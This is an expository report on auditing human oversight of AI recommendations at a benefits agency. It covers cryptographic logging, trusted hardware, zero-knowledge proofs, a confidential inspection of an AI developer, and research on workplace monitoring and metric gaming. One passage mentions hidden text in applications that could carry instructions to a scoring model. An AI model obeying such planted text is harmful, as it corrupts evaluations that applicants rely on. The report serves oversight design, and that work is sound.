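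Removing names from Productivity Score was better than hiding them by default, because customers could not switch them back on. But Microsoft could still reverse that decision in an update. Its ordinary usage reports have hidden names by default since September 2021, but a customer's administrator can restore them.

Microsoft also sells Viva Insights, formerly Workplace Analytics, which gives managers group figures on activity such as meetings and after-hours work. Administrators can set a minimum group size, which is useful but would not by itself have protected the newcomer in the March report.

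All of these products measure how people use office software. Days spent on email or hours spent in meetings provide almost no evidence of whether a reviewer catches an AI system's mistakes.

### Claude's smart reports

In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a product that comes closer to the work of reviewers, because it analyses what employees do with AI. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) describes reports that show an organisation what its teams do with Claude and what that costs. Owners can let team leads who are not administrators run reports on their own groups.

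According to Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports*, the feature is off until an organisation turns it on. Someone with access then chooses a team and a period of up to 28 days, and Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts. The report groups the work by type and cost. Readers can open a group to see individual sessions, each with a one-paragraph summary and a date. Personal conversations appear only in totals, without names or summaries.

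The reports hide users' names by default, according to InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026), but an organisation can choose to link sessions to individuals. The software logs each time someone views the names. It also does not answer questions about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and trade union activity. Anthropic says organisations should not use the reports to evaluate individuals or make employment decisions.

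These protections combine settings and promises. The employer can change the setting that hides names, and the log can show who looked at them only after they have looked. The ban on personnel use depends on managers obeying it, and Anthropic would have difficulty knowing if a manager remembered a report during an appraisal. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB says that a similar promise, a contract forbidding re-identification, should only complement technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore it.

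Removing names from session summaries may not hide caseworkers' identities in a small team. If a summary describes a session on 12 October about housing appeals, and only one of eight caseworkers handles those, the team lead will know whose session it was. Withholding the summaries of individual sessions would protect caseworkers better than removing their names.

Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*, questions how secure the anonymity is, noting that people easily re-identified an earlier set of supposedly anonymous data from Anthropic. The headline exaggerates what the default reports reveal, since they give managers summaries without names, but it is more accurate if the employer turns on attribution.

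Austria's trade union federation, ÖGB, objected soon after the launch. In *Künstliche Intelligenz darf unterstützen, aber nicht ausspionieren* (2026), its digitalisation expert, Sebastian Klocker, warned that employers could use such tools to monitor and evaluate staff even if the supplier says they are for something else. ÖGB wants to ban the use of AI to permanently monitor performance and behaviour. It also wants employers to tell workers what data they collect and why, and to involve works councils before buying the software. Klocker points out that if an Austrian workplace has a works council, the employer already needs its agreement for monitoring that affects human dignity.

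That criticism is fair, because the employer controls the tool's most important privacy setting. A works agreement could require the employer to leave attribution off and to give staff representatives access to the log. The employer would then also be committed to Anthropic's ban on personnel use, and the works council could try to enforce that commitment.

Even with perfect privacy, smart reports would be poor evidence of oversight, because they measure how people use AI, not how well they check it. They could show the agency that its caseworkers use Claude to draft letters, what the drafts cost, and how often sessions run into trouble, but not how many wrong benefit recommendations the caseworkers catch. They might even make careful checking look wasteful. The reports list "rework loops" and output that did not match the request among the common problems, and a caseworker who kept sending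 a draft back until the income figures were right could produce both.

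## Letting outsiders check confidential evidence

The agency calculates every figure it reports, and it has reasons to make them look good. It could leave out planted errors that caseworkers missed, or add a reason to an old override after an applicant complains. An auditor could prevent this by copying all 60,000 records, but would then hold the financial details of thousands of applicants and a full year of every caseworker's decisions. Cryptography lets the auditor check a great deal with far less data. The alternative is to let one trusted person see everything and bind that person to secrecy.

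### Sealing the records

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a hash 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and it should be practically impossible to make a second file with the same hash. If the agency gives the auditor the hash of a record in March and the record itself in December, the auditor can hash the record and check whether the two hashes match.

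A plain hash can give away a record that is easy to guess. Someone who knows everything about a case except whether the caseworker approved or changed the recommendation can hash both versions and see which one matches. The agency should therefore add a long random number to the record before hashing it, and keep that number with the record. The resulting hash is a cryptographic commitment. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, so that nobody can later open it to show different contents.

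The agency should commit to each field of a record separately. It can then show the auditor the recommendation, the action and the reason without revealing the caseworker's code. It can also delete the exact times after six months, as suggested earlier, and the auditor can still check the other fields.

Separate commitments would not show that a record had disappeared. In a chained log, each new hash also covers the one before it:

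*hash 2 = H(hash 1, record 2)*

*H* is the hash function. If someone changes or removes record 500, hash 500 and all later hashes change. The chain alone does not stop the agency from cheating, because a computer could recalculate 60,000 hashes almost instantly. The agency also has to publish the latest hash where it cannot retract it, for instance by sending it to the auditor, the staff representatives and a timestamping service. After that, if it rewrites an earlier record, the recalculated hash will not match the published one. Weekly publication still gives the agency up to a week to alter the latest 1,150 or so records, so daily publication is better. Everyone must get the same hash, or the agency could keep one log for the auditor and another for the staff.

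Checking one record in a long chain means working through all the hashes after it. A Merkle tree makes the check quicker. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. For 60,000 records this takes 16 rounds, so the agency can prove that a record belongs to the tree by supplying 16 other hashes.

A commitment cannot show that the agency included every case, so the auditor should compare the number of records with counts the agency does not control, such as the treasury's list of payments and a postal contractor's count of refusal letters.

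### Sealed records of weapons use

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a similar scheme for a treaty that would ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves but allow weapons under remote human control. Inspectors could hardly tell the two apart by examining them, because new software might be enough to convert one into the other. They would instead check, after an attack, that a person had ordered it.

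The state would keep a record of each attack, including what the operator saw, the commands, codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. A device on the control console would store the hash of that record and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because its design would be public. A second box on the weapon would record when it fired. Inspectors would collect the hashes on regular visits and could check that the command came before the shot. They could ask for the record itself only if they had enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack, and even then the state could choose which details to reveal.

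The agency could copy the idea of comparing two times. Its commitment to a caseworker's decision should predate the letter telling the applicant about it. If the commitment is newer, someone may have written the record after the letter.

The video is a worse model because it would show that someone operated the controls, but not whether that person had thought about the target. Gubrud and Altmann also concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. And filming people's hands is easier to justify when they are firing missiles than when they are deciding benefit claims.

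Opening records only on suspicion protects military secrets, but it would miss most rubber-stamping at the agency. If a caseworker carelessly approves a wrong refusal and the applicant doesn't appeal, nobody has reason to suspect that case.

### Choosing records after the commitment

The auditor should therefore pick records at random, and only after the agency has published its commitment, when the agency can no longer change the records.

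The agency may worry in turn that the auditor is targeting a particular caseworker, so the two can choose the sample together. The agency commits to a secret number, the auditor announces another, and the agency then reveals its own. A public program uses the sum of the two numbers to select the records, so neither side can steer the choice.

Suppose the agency has altered 1% of its records, or 600. Each record the auditor picks has a 99% chance of being intact, so the chance that all 300 records in a sample are intact is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered record. Conversely, if all 300 records are clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any clean sample, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of records checked. One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

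| Altered records, of 60,000 | Chance that 300 random records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (5%) | Over 99.9% | About 60 |
| 600 (1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 60 (0.1%) | 26% | About 2,900 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 57,000 |

The size of the archive hardly matters when the sample is a small part of it. An agency with 600,000 records, 1% of them altered, would also need a sample of about 300. But random sampling is poor at finding rare tampering. If an official changed a single record to hide a bribe, a sample of 0.5% of the records would miss it 99.5% of the time. The auditor should also open the records behind complaints and appeals, but leave them out of the calculation because they are not a random selection.

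A failure can be anything the auditor can recognise, as long as the auditor defines it in advance. A record could fail if it doesn't match the commitment, if the decision differs from the one in the applicant's letter, or if the caseworker approved the application without opening any documents. A record the agency cannot find must also count as a failure, or the agency would have a reason to lose records that could embarrass it.

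A sample of 300 decisions contains only seven or eight by each caseworker on average. The sample is large enough to draw some conclusions about the office but far too small to rank its staff.

The sample is less useful for checking the override rate itself. If the true rate is 3%, the auditor should expect nine overrides among 300 records, but could easily find as few as four or as many as 15, giving an estimate anywhere from 1.3% to 5%. To check the reported 3% precisely, someone has to repeat the calculation on all 60,000 records.

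### Running the calculation on trusted hardware

A computer can check confidential records without showing them to the auditor. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory. Even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change them while the program runs. The chip can also sign a statement that identifies the program it loaded, and an outsider can verify the statement remotely, a process called remote attestation.

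Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using such chips in public bodies that score grant applications with the help of a large language model. A funding body wants to keep its scoring criteria secret so that applicants cannot write to please the model. A rejected applicant, however, may want proof that the body used the approved model on the application as submitted. The proposal has five main steps:

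1. Software hashes the original application, removes hidden text that could contain instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version. It keeps a report of anything suspicious.
2. The chip hashes the model, the scoring criteria and the instructions, and signs the result.
3. An independent verifier compares that result with a published list of the hashes of approved versions.
4. The model scores the application inside the protected area. The chip signs the scores together with the hashes and a timestamp from a trusted authority.
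5. The funding body stores the signed bundle in a log that uses a Merkle tree.

A human panel then makes the funding decision, which the funding body records separately. The bundle is therefore evidence of what the panel received from the AI system, but it cannot show whether the panel considered the scores or simply adopted them.

The benefits agency could use the same kind of chip to check figures about its caseworkers. The agency, the auditor and the staff representatives first agree on a short program and publish its hash. The program reads all 60,000 records, recalculates the root of the Merkle tree, and stops if the result differs from the published root. Otherwise it releases only the override rate, signed by the chip. The program could also add the noise that differential privacy requires, as long as every run produces the same noise.

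They need to agree on the program beforehand because the agency could correctly calculate a badly chosen figure. Pistillo and colleagues complain that each frontier AI company uses its own metrics to disclose how much work and decision-making it hands to AI agents. A chip could confirm that each company had calculated its figures correctly, but the results would still be hard to compare.

The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which controls the keys behind the signatures and writes some of the chip's software. Bicakci warns that a hostile state with detailed knowledge of a chip might be able to forge the chip's statements, and suggests using chips from several manufacturers for important decisions.

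A more ordinary danger is that the agency itself might keep the list of approved programs. It could then approve a program that left out awkward cases, and the chip would still confirm that an approved program had run. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list. Speed should not be a problem for the agency, because counting decisions takes far less computation than running a language model.

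### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it does not depend on a chip manufacturer. Suppose an auditor cannot tell red from green, and a colleague wants to prove that two balls differ in colour without saying which is which. The auditor hides the balls, chooses at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the colleague whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the colleague could only guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the auditor can be confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

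Real proofs use mathematics instead of balls and can cover whole calculations. For example, the agency could prove that the records behind its published commitment contain exactly 1,800 overrides. If caseworkers sign their decisions digitally, it could also prove that one of its 40 authorised caseworkers signed each decision, without revealing which one.

Proofs about large AI models take a lot of computing power but are now feasible. In April 2026, Bicakci judged that they took too much computing power for the language models a funding body would use. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) described FlashProve, a system for proving that a response came from a model to which the provider had committed. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.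 With that overhead, a supplier might prove a random sample of its recommendations but probably not all of them. Such a proof would confirm that a recommendation in the agency's records came from the stated version of the system, but it would not cover the caseworker's review.

Zero-knowledge proofs have a deeper problem when a claim depends on someone's judgment. Suppose the agency wants to prove, without showing the auditor any files, that 380 of 400 sampled decisions were right. A computer can't settle that from the records alone, because a benefits expert has to judge each case. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method works for every claim that relies on an outside source, such as human judgment or a laboratory test.

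One example is a company that wants to prove it has a drug molecule that passes every test, without revealing the molecule's structure. The outside source is a laboratory that tests any structure it receives. In two possible worlds, the laboratory gives the same results for every molecule except the secret one. In the first, the secret molecule passes every test and the company is honest. In the second, no molecule passes every test, but the company pretends that its molecule does and sends exactly the same messages.

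If the buyer never asks the laboratory about that molecule, the buyer sees the same thing in both worlds and cannot tell the honest company from the dishonest one. To ask about it, the buyer has to know its structure, which is then no longer secret. Giving the buyer more time doesn't help, and neither does debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The formal proof treats the laboratory's answers as random, and the result concerns claims in general, so a private check may still be possible for some particular claims.

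Chiesa and colleagues also show how to avoid the problem. The outside source digitally signs each answer together with its question, so anyone can check that the answer is genuine without asking again. At the agency, the expert would sign an opinion on each of the 400 files. The agency would then prove that it holds 400 validly signed opinions on the files behind its commitment, and that 380 of them support the caseworker. The auditor would see neither the files nor the individual opinions.

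The auditor then has to trust the expert, who sees every file, to sign only honest opinions. If the expert works for the agency and hopes for promotion, those opinions are not independent, even if the mathematics is flawless. For a single check of 400 cases, it may be simpler to have an outside expert read the files and report the total.

### Perfect records of careless reviews

None of these methods can prove that a caseworker thought about a case. Suppose all 40 caseworkers approve nearly everything after a glance. The agency could still commit to their records on time, open any 300 of them unaltered, and calculate the override rate correctly on a trusted chip. Having caseworkers sign each decision wouldn't help, because they could sign just as carelessly. The cryptography would prove only that the records had not changed since the agency sealed them and that the calculations were right.

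The agency can still make the evidence that review catches errors look stronger than it is. In the planted-error test described earlier, each of the 30 files with an error went to four caseworkers, who caught the error in 72 of the 120 reviews. Suppose all four missed it in five of those files. After seeing the results, the agency could declare those five files unfair, drop them, and report 72 out of 100. Its detection rate would rise from 60% to 72%.

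To prevent this, the person who keeps the list of planted cases should commit to the files and the correct answers before the test begins. The agency could still exclude a file that turned out to be ambiguous, but it would have to tell the auditor and explain why.

### An inspector bound to secrecy

A human inspector can ask follow-up questions and notice when an accurate figure is misleading. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out such an inspection at Anthropic in 2026. It was investigating how much AI speeds up the company's own research, not how well people oversee AI, but the arrangement illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of confidential access.

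The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

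Outsiders can read the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but not most of the reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the report states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is much better than not knowing that anything was removed.

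During the inspection, METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August, and its emphasis differed from the public version's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, and METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is below 2, but most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean something lower. Someone had to read both versions to see this difference, because hashes could have shown only that nobody had altered the documents.

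METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

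That record is a reason to trust METR, but others still cannot check its work. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), dated 4 December, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that Anthropic could show the committee the material privately even if it had good reason not to publish it.

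Byrne's argument is persuasive. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second confidential reader could be valuable, although each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. Anthropic could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report now, so that anyone who received a copy later could confirm that it was unchanged.

Heavy redaction can be avoided. Earlier in 2026, METR examined the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

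Redaction should do less damage at the benefits agency than in Anthropic's case, where the company regarded the decisive evidence itself as commercially sensitive. The agency mainly has to protect the names and private details of applicants and caseworkers, and an inspector can usually leave those out without weakening the findings. If the inspector finds that caseworkers have six minutes per application instead of twenty, the agency has no good reason to remove that from the public report.

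The inspection contract should therefore let the agency remove personal data but not findings. It should let the inspector state what the agency removed and why, and show the full report to a second inspector bound by the same rules. The inspector could then open the 300 random records, decide some of the cases again, and talk to caseworkers without their managers present. Caseworkers need confidentiality as much as the agency does, so the contract should forbid the inspector from telling managers who said what or whose decisions were wrong, unless there is evidence of serious misconduct.

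## Finding out how reviewers respond and agreeing the rules with them

The agency's evidence comes from caseworkers who know they are being measured, which can change how they work. They may check more carefully, or they may learn to produce whatever numbers make them look good. If caseworkers made 500 of last year's 1,800 overrides to please a manager, even a perfectly sealed log of all 1,800 would mislead the auditor. To learn how caseworkers react, the agency can draw on decades of research on monitoring in other jobs and ask its own caseworkers.

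### Stress, output and rule-breaking

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. Monitored people reported more stress than unmonitored ones (a correlation of 0.19) and felt more strongly that their privacy had suffered (0.34). The correlation with performance was only 0.05, which is compatible with no effect. If an employer monitored half of a large workforce, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker was more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

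The stated purpose of monitoring seemed to matter more for performance than for stress. Monitoring for safety or record-keeping was associated with slightly better performance (0.16), but monitoring without a stated purpose was not (−0.07). Monitoring was associated with higher stress for every purpose with data. No study measured stress when the purpose was training, which is probably the purpose employers would most like to give.

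Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*, reached similar conclusions from 70 samples. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (0.11), slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the employer's resources (0.09). It had no relationship with performance (−0.01). The two analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

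Monitoring that gave workers feedback had a much stronger link with stress (0.27) than monitoring that did not (−0.02). Dissatisfaction also seemed greater where workers had performance targets, though that difference is less certain. A dashboard that shows caseworkers their override rate beside a target would combine both features.

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that monitored people were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. This may have been because employers monitor staff they already distrust, so the researchers ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They gave everyone a set of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more.

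Thiel and colleagues think monitoring makes people feel less responsible for what they do. Monitored participants were more likely to say that whoever ran the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. A caseworker who felt that way might approve a doubtful refusal, assuming the monitoring would catch any mistake. But cheating in a short experiment is very different from neglecting a real applicant, and fair treatment reduced monitoring's effect on people's sense of responsibility. The researchers also acknowledge that monitoring can deter specific offences, such as theft by restaurant staff.

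Explaining the monitoring may help too. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, randomised both whether workers in an online labour market were under surveillance and whether they heard a reason for the decision. On average, surveillance had no significant effect on performance. Workers who got no explanation produced less, whether the employer had introduced surveillance or removed it.

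### A curtain in a phone factory

The best-known evidence that privacy can improve work comes from a mobile phone factory in southern China. For *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), three Chinese-born students took ordinary jobs on the assembly lines, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Their co-workers taught them faster ways to do each task, and to switch to the official method whenever a manager came into view. The open floor made this easy, because workers could see managers from far away and recognise them by their hats.

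Bernstein returned with two more students and, at a worker's suggestion, put curtains around two randomly chosen lines. Each line ran a day and a night shift, so the experiment compared four shifts behind curtains with 28 in the open. Over five months, output behind the curtains rose from an average of 216 fault-free devices an hour to 240, while output on the other lines stayed at about 218. The estimated gain was between 15 and 25 devices an hour, depending on the statistical model. Workers said they had used the privacy to fix small problems, try out ideas and avoid interruptions.

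Managers could still follow each line's output and faults on their computers, so the curtains hid only how people worked. The agency could do the same by testing whether caseworkers catch errors and leaving them alone while they read.

The comparison is limited because only two lines had curtains and the workers' private methods happened to be good. Reviewers may also have bad methods, like the contractors who let a chatbot grade answers for them. Factory managers soon find out about a faulty phone, but an agency may never discover a wrong refusal unless the applicant appeals. Privacy during review is therefore much safer at an agency that regularly measures how many errors its caseworkers catch.

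### From other jobs to reviewing AI

Most of this research measured how fast or how much people worked. Siegel and colleagues note that field studies have concentrated on call centres, where work is highly standardised. Half the studies in their analysis date from 2009 or earlier. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Such results are weak evidence of whether a caseworker would notice that a payslip had been counted twice.

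The findings on stress are more likely to carry over, since they appear in many kinds of work. Siegel and colleagues found no link between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies but a correlation of 0.16 in workplaces. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of more than 3,500 Canadian workers in which those who felt watched reported more pressure and less autonomy. People under pressure may also be quicker to notice surveillance, so the study cannot show whether feeling watched caused the pressure or the reverse.

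*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) is a much closer comparison. In its experiment, 450 freelancers sorted images into categories with help from an AI system. They answered first, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. An evaluator's assessment would help decide who got further work at double the pay. Some freelancers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

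When their reliance on AI was visible, freelancers switched answers in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also got no better at choosing when to accept the AI's advice.

These workers followed the AI less often but got no better at telling when it was wrong. An auditor worried about rubber-stamping might welcome that change, but it would do more harm than good at the agency, where 19 in 20 recommendations are correct. Permanent staff might react less than these freelancers, who were doing a half-hour job and competing for another. The freelancers' fears were realistic, though. When Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay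 depended only on the accuracy of the worker they were paired with.

Reviewers can also find oversight unpleasant when nobody is monitoring them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most began by regrading every answer, found that they didn't have time, and described feeling frustrated, bored or useless. They wanted a clear account of their responsibilities, information about the AI's weaknesses, and contact with other reviewers.

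The experience of twelve workshop participants suggests another way to misread a log, though so small a group cannot represent reviewers in general. After a while, they proposed skimming most answers and concentrating on important ones, such as those where a student would fail. A caseworker who did the same would have many very short review times, and a manager might mistake this sensible plan for carelessness.

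### How people satisfy a metric

A large medical-device company in China required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. People who fell short got a warning, then a fine. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the text and time of every query. Among employees who used the assistant at all, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity surged towards the end of each month, and 31% of queries were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work.

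The company later halved the target, and its branches adopted the change at different times, which allowed a comparison. The lower target cut the number of queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. The original target had done some good, because many people first tried the assistant after the target came in. But judging adoption by the number of queries would have greatly overestimated useful work.

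The agency's figures invite similar reactions, which leave traces in the data. Each trace can also have an innocent explanation.

| Figure | Likely reaction | Trace in the data | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate, with a target | Token overrides | Totals bunch at the target; a second person rejects more of the overrides | The system has got worse, and cases are harder to judge |
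| Override rate, with a penalty for overriding | Deference | Overrides drop when the penalty begins | The system has improved |
| Review time | Idle screens | Times rise, but caseworkers open no more documents | Caseworkers are reading printouts |
| Written reasons | Copying | The same reason would fit many files | Many cases really are alike |
| Planted errors | Warnings to colleagues | Later readers of a file catch more errors than earlier ones | Caseworkers are improving with practice |

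Suppose managers learn that 5% of recommendations are wrong and tell each caseworker to override 5%. Overrides would rise from 1,800 to 3,000 a year. If caseworkers chose the extra 1,200 at random from the recommendations they now approve, only about 45 of those would be wrong. Wrong decisions would rise from 3,200 to about 4,300 a year, even though the override rate would match the error rate.

Figures can also be suspiciously steady. In the factory Bernstein studied, a whiteboard showed each line's hourly output, and one of the students noticed that the figures always matched the target. A worker explained that managers would complain if they didn't. At the agency, a team that reviews 1,000 applications a month and overrides 3% of them would average 30 overrides a month, but the count would typically vary by about five through chance alone. A team that reported between 29 and 31 every month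 would probably be managing the number.

Deference is harder to detect, because a caseworker who notices an error and approves it anyway leaves the same record as one who notices nothing. The planted-error test can help if the penalty for overriding applies only to some cases. Suppose a manager has to sign any override worth more than €500 a month. If caseworkers corrected 65% of planted errors worth €450 but only 35% of those worth €550, the signature requirement would be the most likely cause of the difference.

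*It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), which draws on interviews and Reddit posts, describes workers who responded to monitoring with technological hacks, among other tactics. A caseworker can lengthen their recorded review times simply by leaving files open. The agency can check for this by comparing the recorded times with its rosters. A team of eight has 1,760 hours a year for its 12,000 reviews. If its average recorded time were 12 minutes, the reviews would add up to 2,400 hours, so files must have been open while people did something else.

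People who honestly try to satisfy a time measure can also fail to achieve its purpose. Bernstein and Li (2025), in *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data*, studied a service organisation that let employees see daily records of their time that only supervisors had seen before. The employees' unproductive time fell by 11%, but they shifted much of that time to whatever other activity was most convenient, which was not necessarily productive work.

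The agency could check for copied reasons by giving an outside reader a caseworker's reason and two case files, and asking which file the reason belongs to. If a reason would fit any case, the reader has a 50% chance of picking the right file. If the reader matched 60 out of 100 reasons correctly, probably only about 20 of the 100 contained anything specific to the case.

Having AI grade the reasons would be cheaper, but it might make them worse. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for images, and told some that ChatGPT would judge the captions and others that a graduate student would. People with the AI judge wrote longer captions in less time, but the quality was lower than that of captions of the same length written for the graduate student. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which the study detected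 mainly from pasted text. The pasted captions tended to be better than the others, so pasting does not explain the drop in quality, but it does show that polished writing is poor evidence that the writer has thought about it.

Caseworkers may warn one another about planted cases, much as the factory workers warned one another that managers were coming. In the planned test, four caseworkers see each of the 30 files that contain an error. If first readers caught 50% of the errors and fourth readers caught 80%, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The agency could then release some new files late in the quarter. If detection fell back to 50% on those, caseworkers had probably been sharing answers.

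The agency can run all these checks on team or office figures, or on records without names. Otherwise, it could use the risk of gaming to justify the detailed monitoring it had avoided. The better response to gaming is usually to make sure nobody's pay or reputation depends on the override rate, so that caseworkers have little reason to manipulate it.

### Asking the caseworkers

The medical-device company's headquarters cut its target without having looked at a single query, after branches reported that employees found 200 queries a month difficult and time-consuming. The logs later supported those reports. Caseworkers similarly know things that are hard to find in records, such as whether a manager sighs at every override.

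In November 2025, researchers surveyed more than 700 workers in UK call centres and found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance had their voices constantly recorded, usually with software that analyses the mood of the call. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) combines the survey with interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. The representatives described unexplained drops in workers' scores and a fear that the software penalised accents. They also said the scores could change the variable part of workers' pay by up to 40%. The representatives have a stake in the matter and their reports do not prove that the software is biased, but an auditor can use them to decide what to test.

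The agency's survey should mostly ask about working conditions. "Do you have enough time to check the income evidence?" and "Has a manager discouraged you from overriding?" are easier to answer honestly than "Do you rubber-stamp?", and the answers make it clearer what to fix. A union or university should run the survey and report results only for the whole office. The survey should not ask for people's team, age or length of service, because in an office of 40 those details could identify someone.

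Some caseworkers will not reply. If 32 of 40 answer and 24 of them say they lack time, that is 75% of replies, but the figure for the whole office could be from 60% to 80%, depending on the other eight. Caseworkers may also exaggerate their workload to get more staff. The auditor can compare their answers with the roster, which allows at most 8.8 minutes per case.

An annual survey is too slow for some problems, such as an instruction to approve everything before the end of the month. EU law protects people who report breaches in many areas, including data protection, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But a caseload that makes careful review impossible may not clearly break any law, so the agency should promise the same protection for good-faith reports about the quality of oversight. It should also let caseworkers send these reports to someone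 outside their own management, such as the auditor.

### Hiding an answer behind a coin

Some questions are too risky for caseworkers to answer even in an anonymous survey. Randomised response lets them answer without revealing the truth about themselves. It resembles the earlier method in which computers reverse some answers, but caseworkers need only a coin. Suppose the question is whether, at least once a week, they approve a recommendation without checking the file.

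1. Each caseworker tosses a coin in private.
2. On heads, the caseworker answers "yes", whatever the truth is.
3. On tails, the caseworker answers truthfully.

If 16 of the 40 caseworkers (40%) rubber-stamp in this sense, about 20 people will answer "yes" because of the coin, and about eight of the other 20 will do so truthfully. That makes 28, or 70%. To work backwards, the survey team doubles the share of "yes" answers and subtracts one:

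*2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40*

The coin protects caseworkers because 12 of the 28 people who answer "yes" would be people who don't rubber-stamp. A manager who saw one person's "yes" could raise the estimated chance that this person rubber-stamps from 40% to only 57%.

However, the result is very imprecise. The standard error is 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or 14.5 percentage points, so the survey could easily produce an estimate anywhere from about 12% to 68%. A direct question would have a standard error of 7.7 points if everyone answered honestly. Both figures treat the 40 caseworkers as a sample of the people who might do this job. If we only want to know about these 40, the standard error is about 12 points, all of it from the coin tosses. With 400 reviewers, the standard error would fall to 4.6 points, which is precise enough to be useful.

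Randomised response also depends on people following the rules. Some innocent caseworkers may dislike saying "yes" just because their coin came up heads. If four people with heads answered "no" instead, the expected number of "yes" answers would fall from 28 to 24, and the estimate would drop from 40% to 20%.

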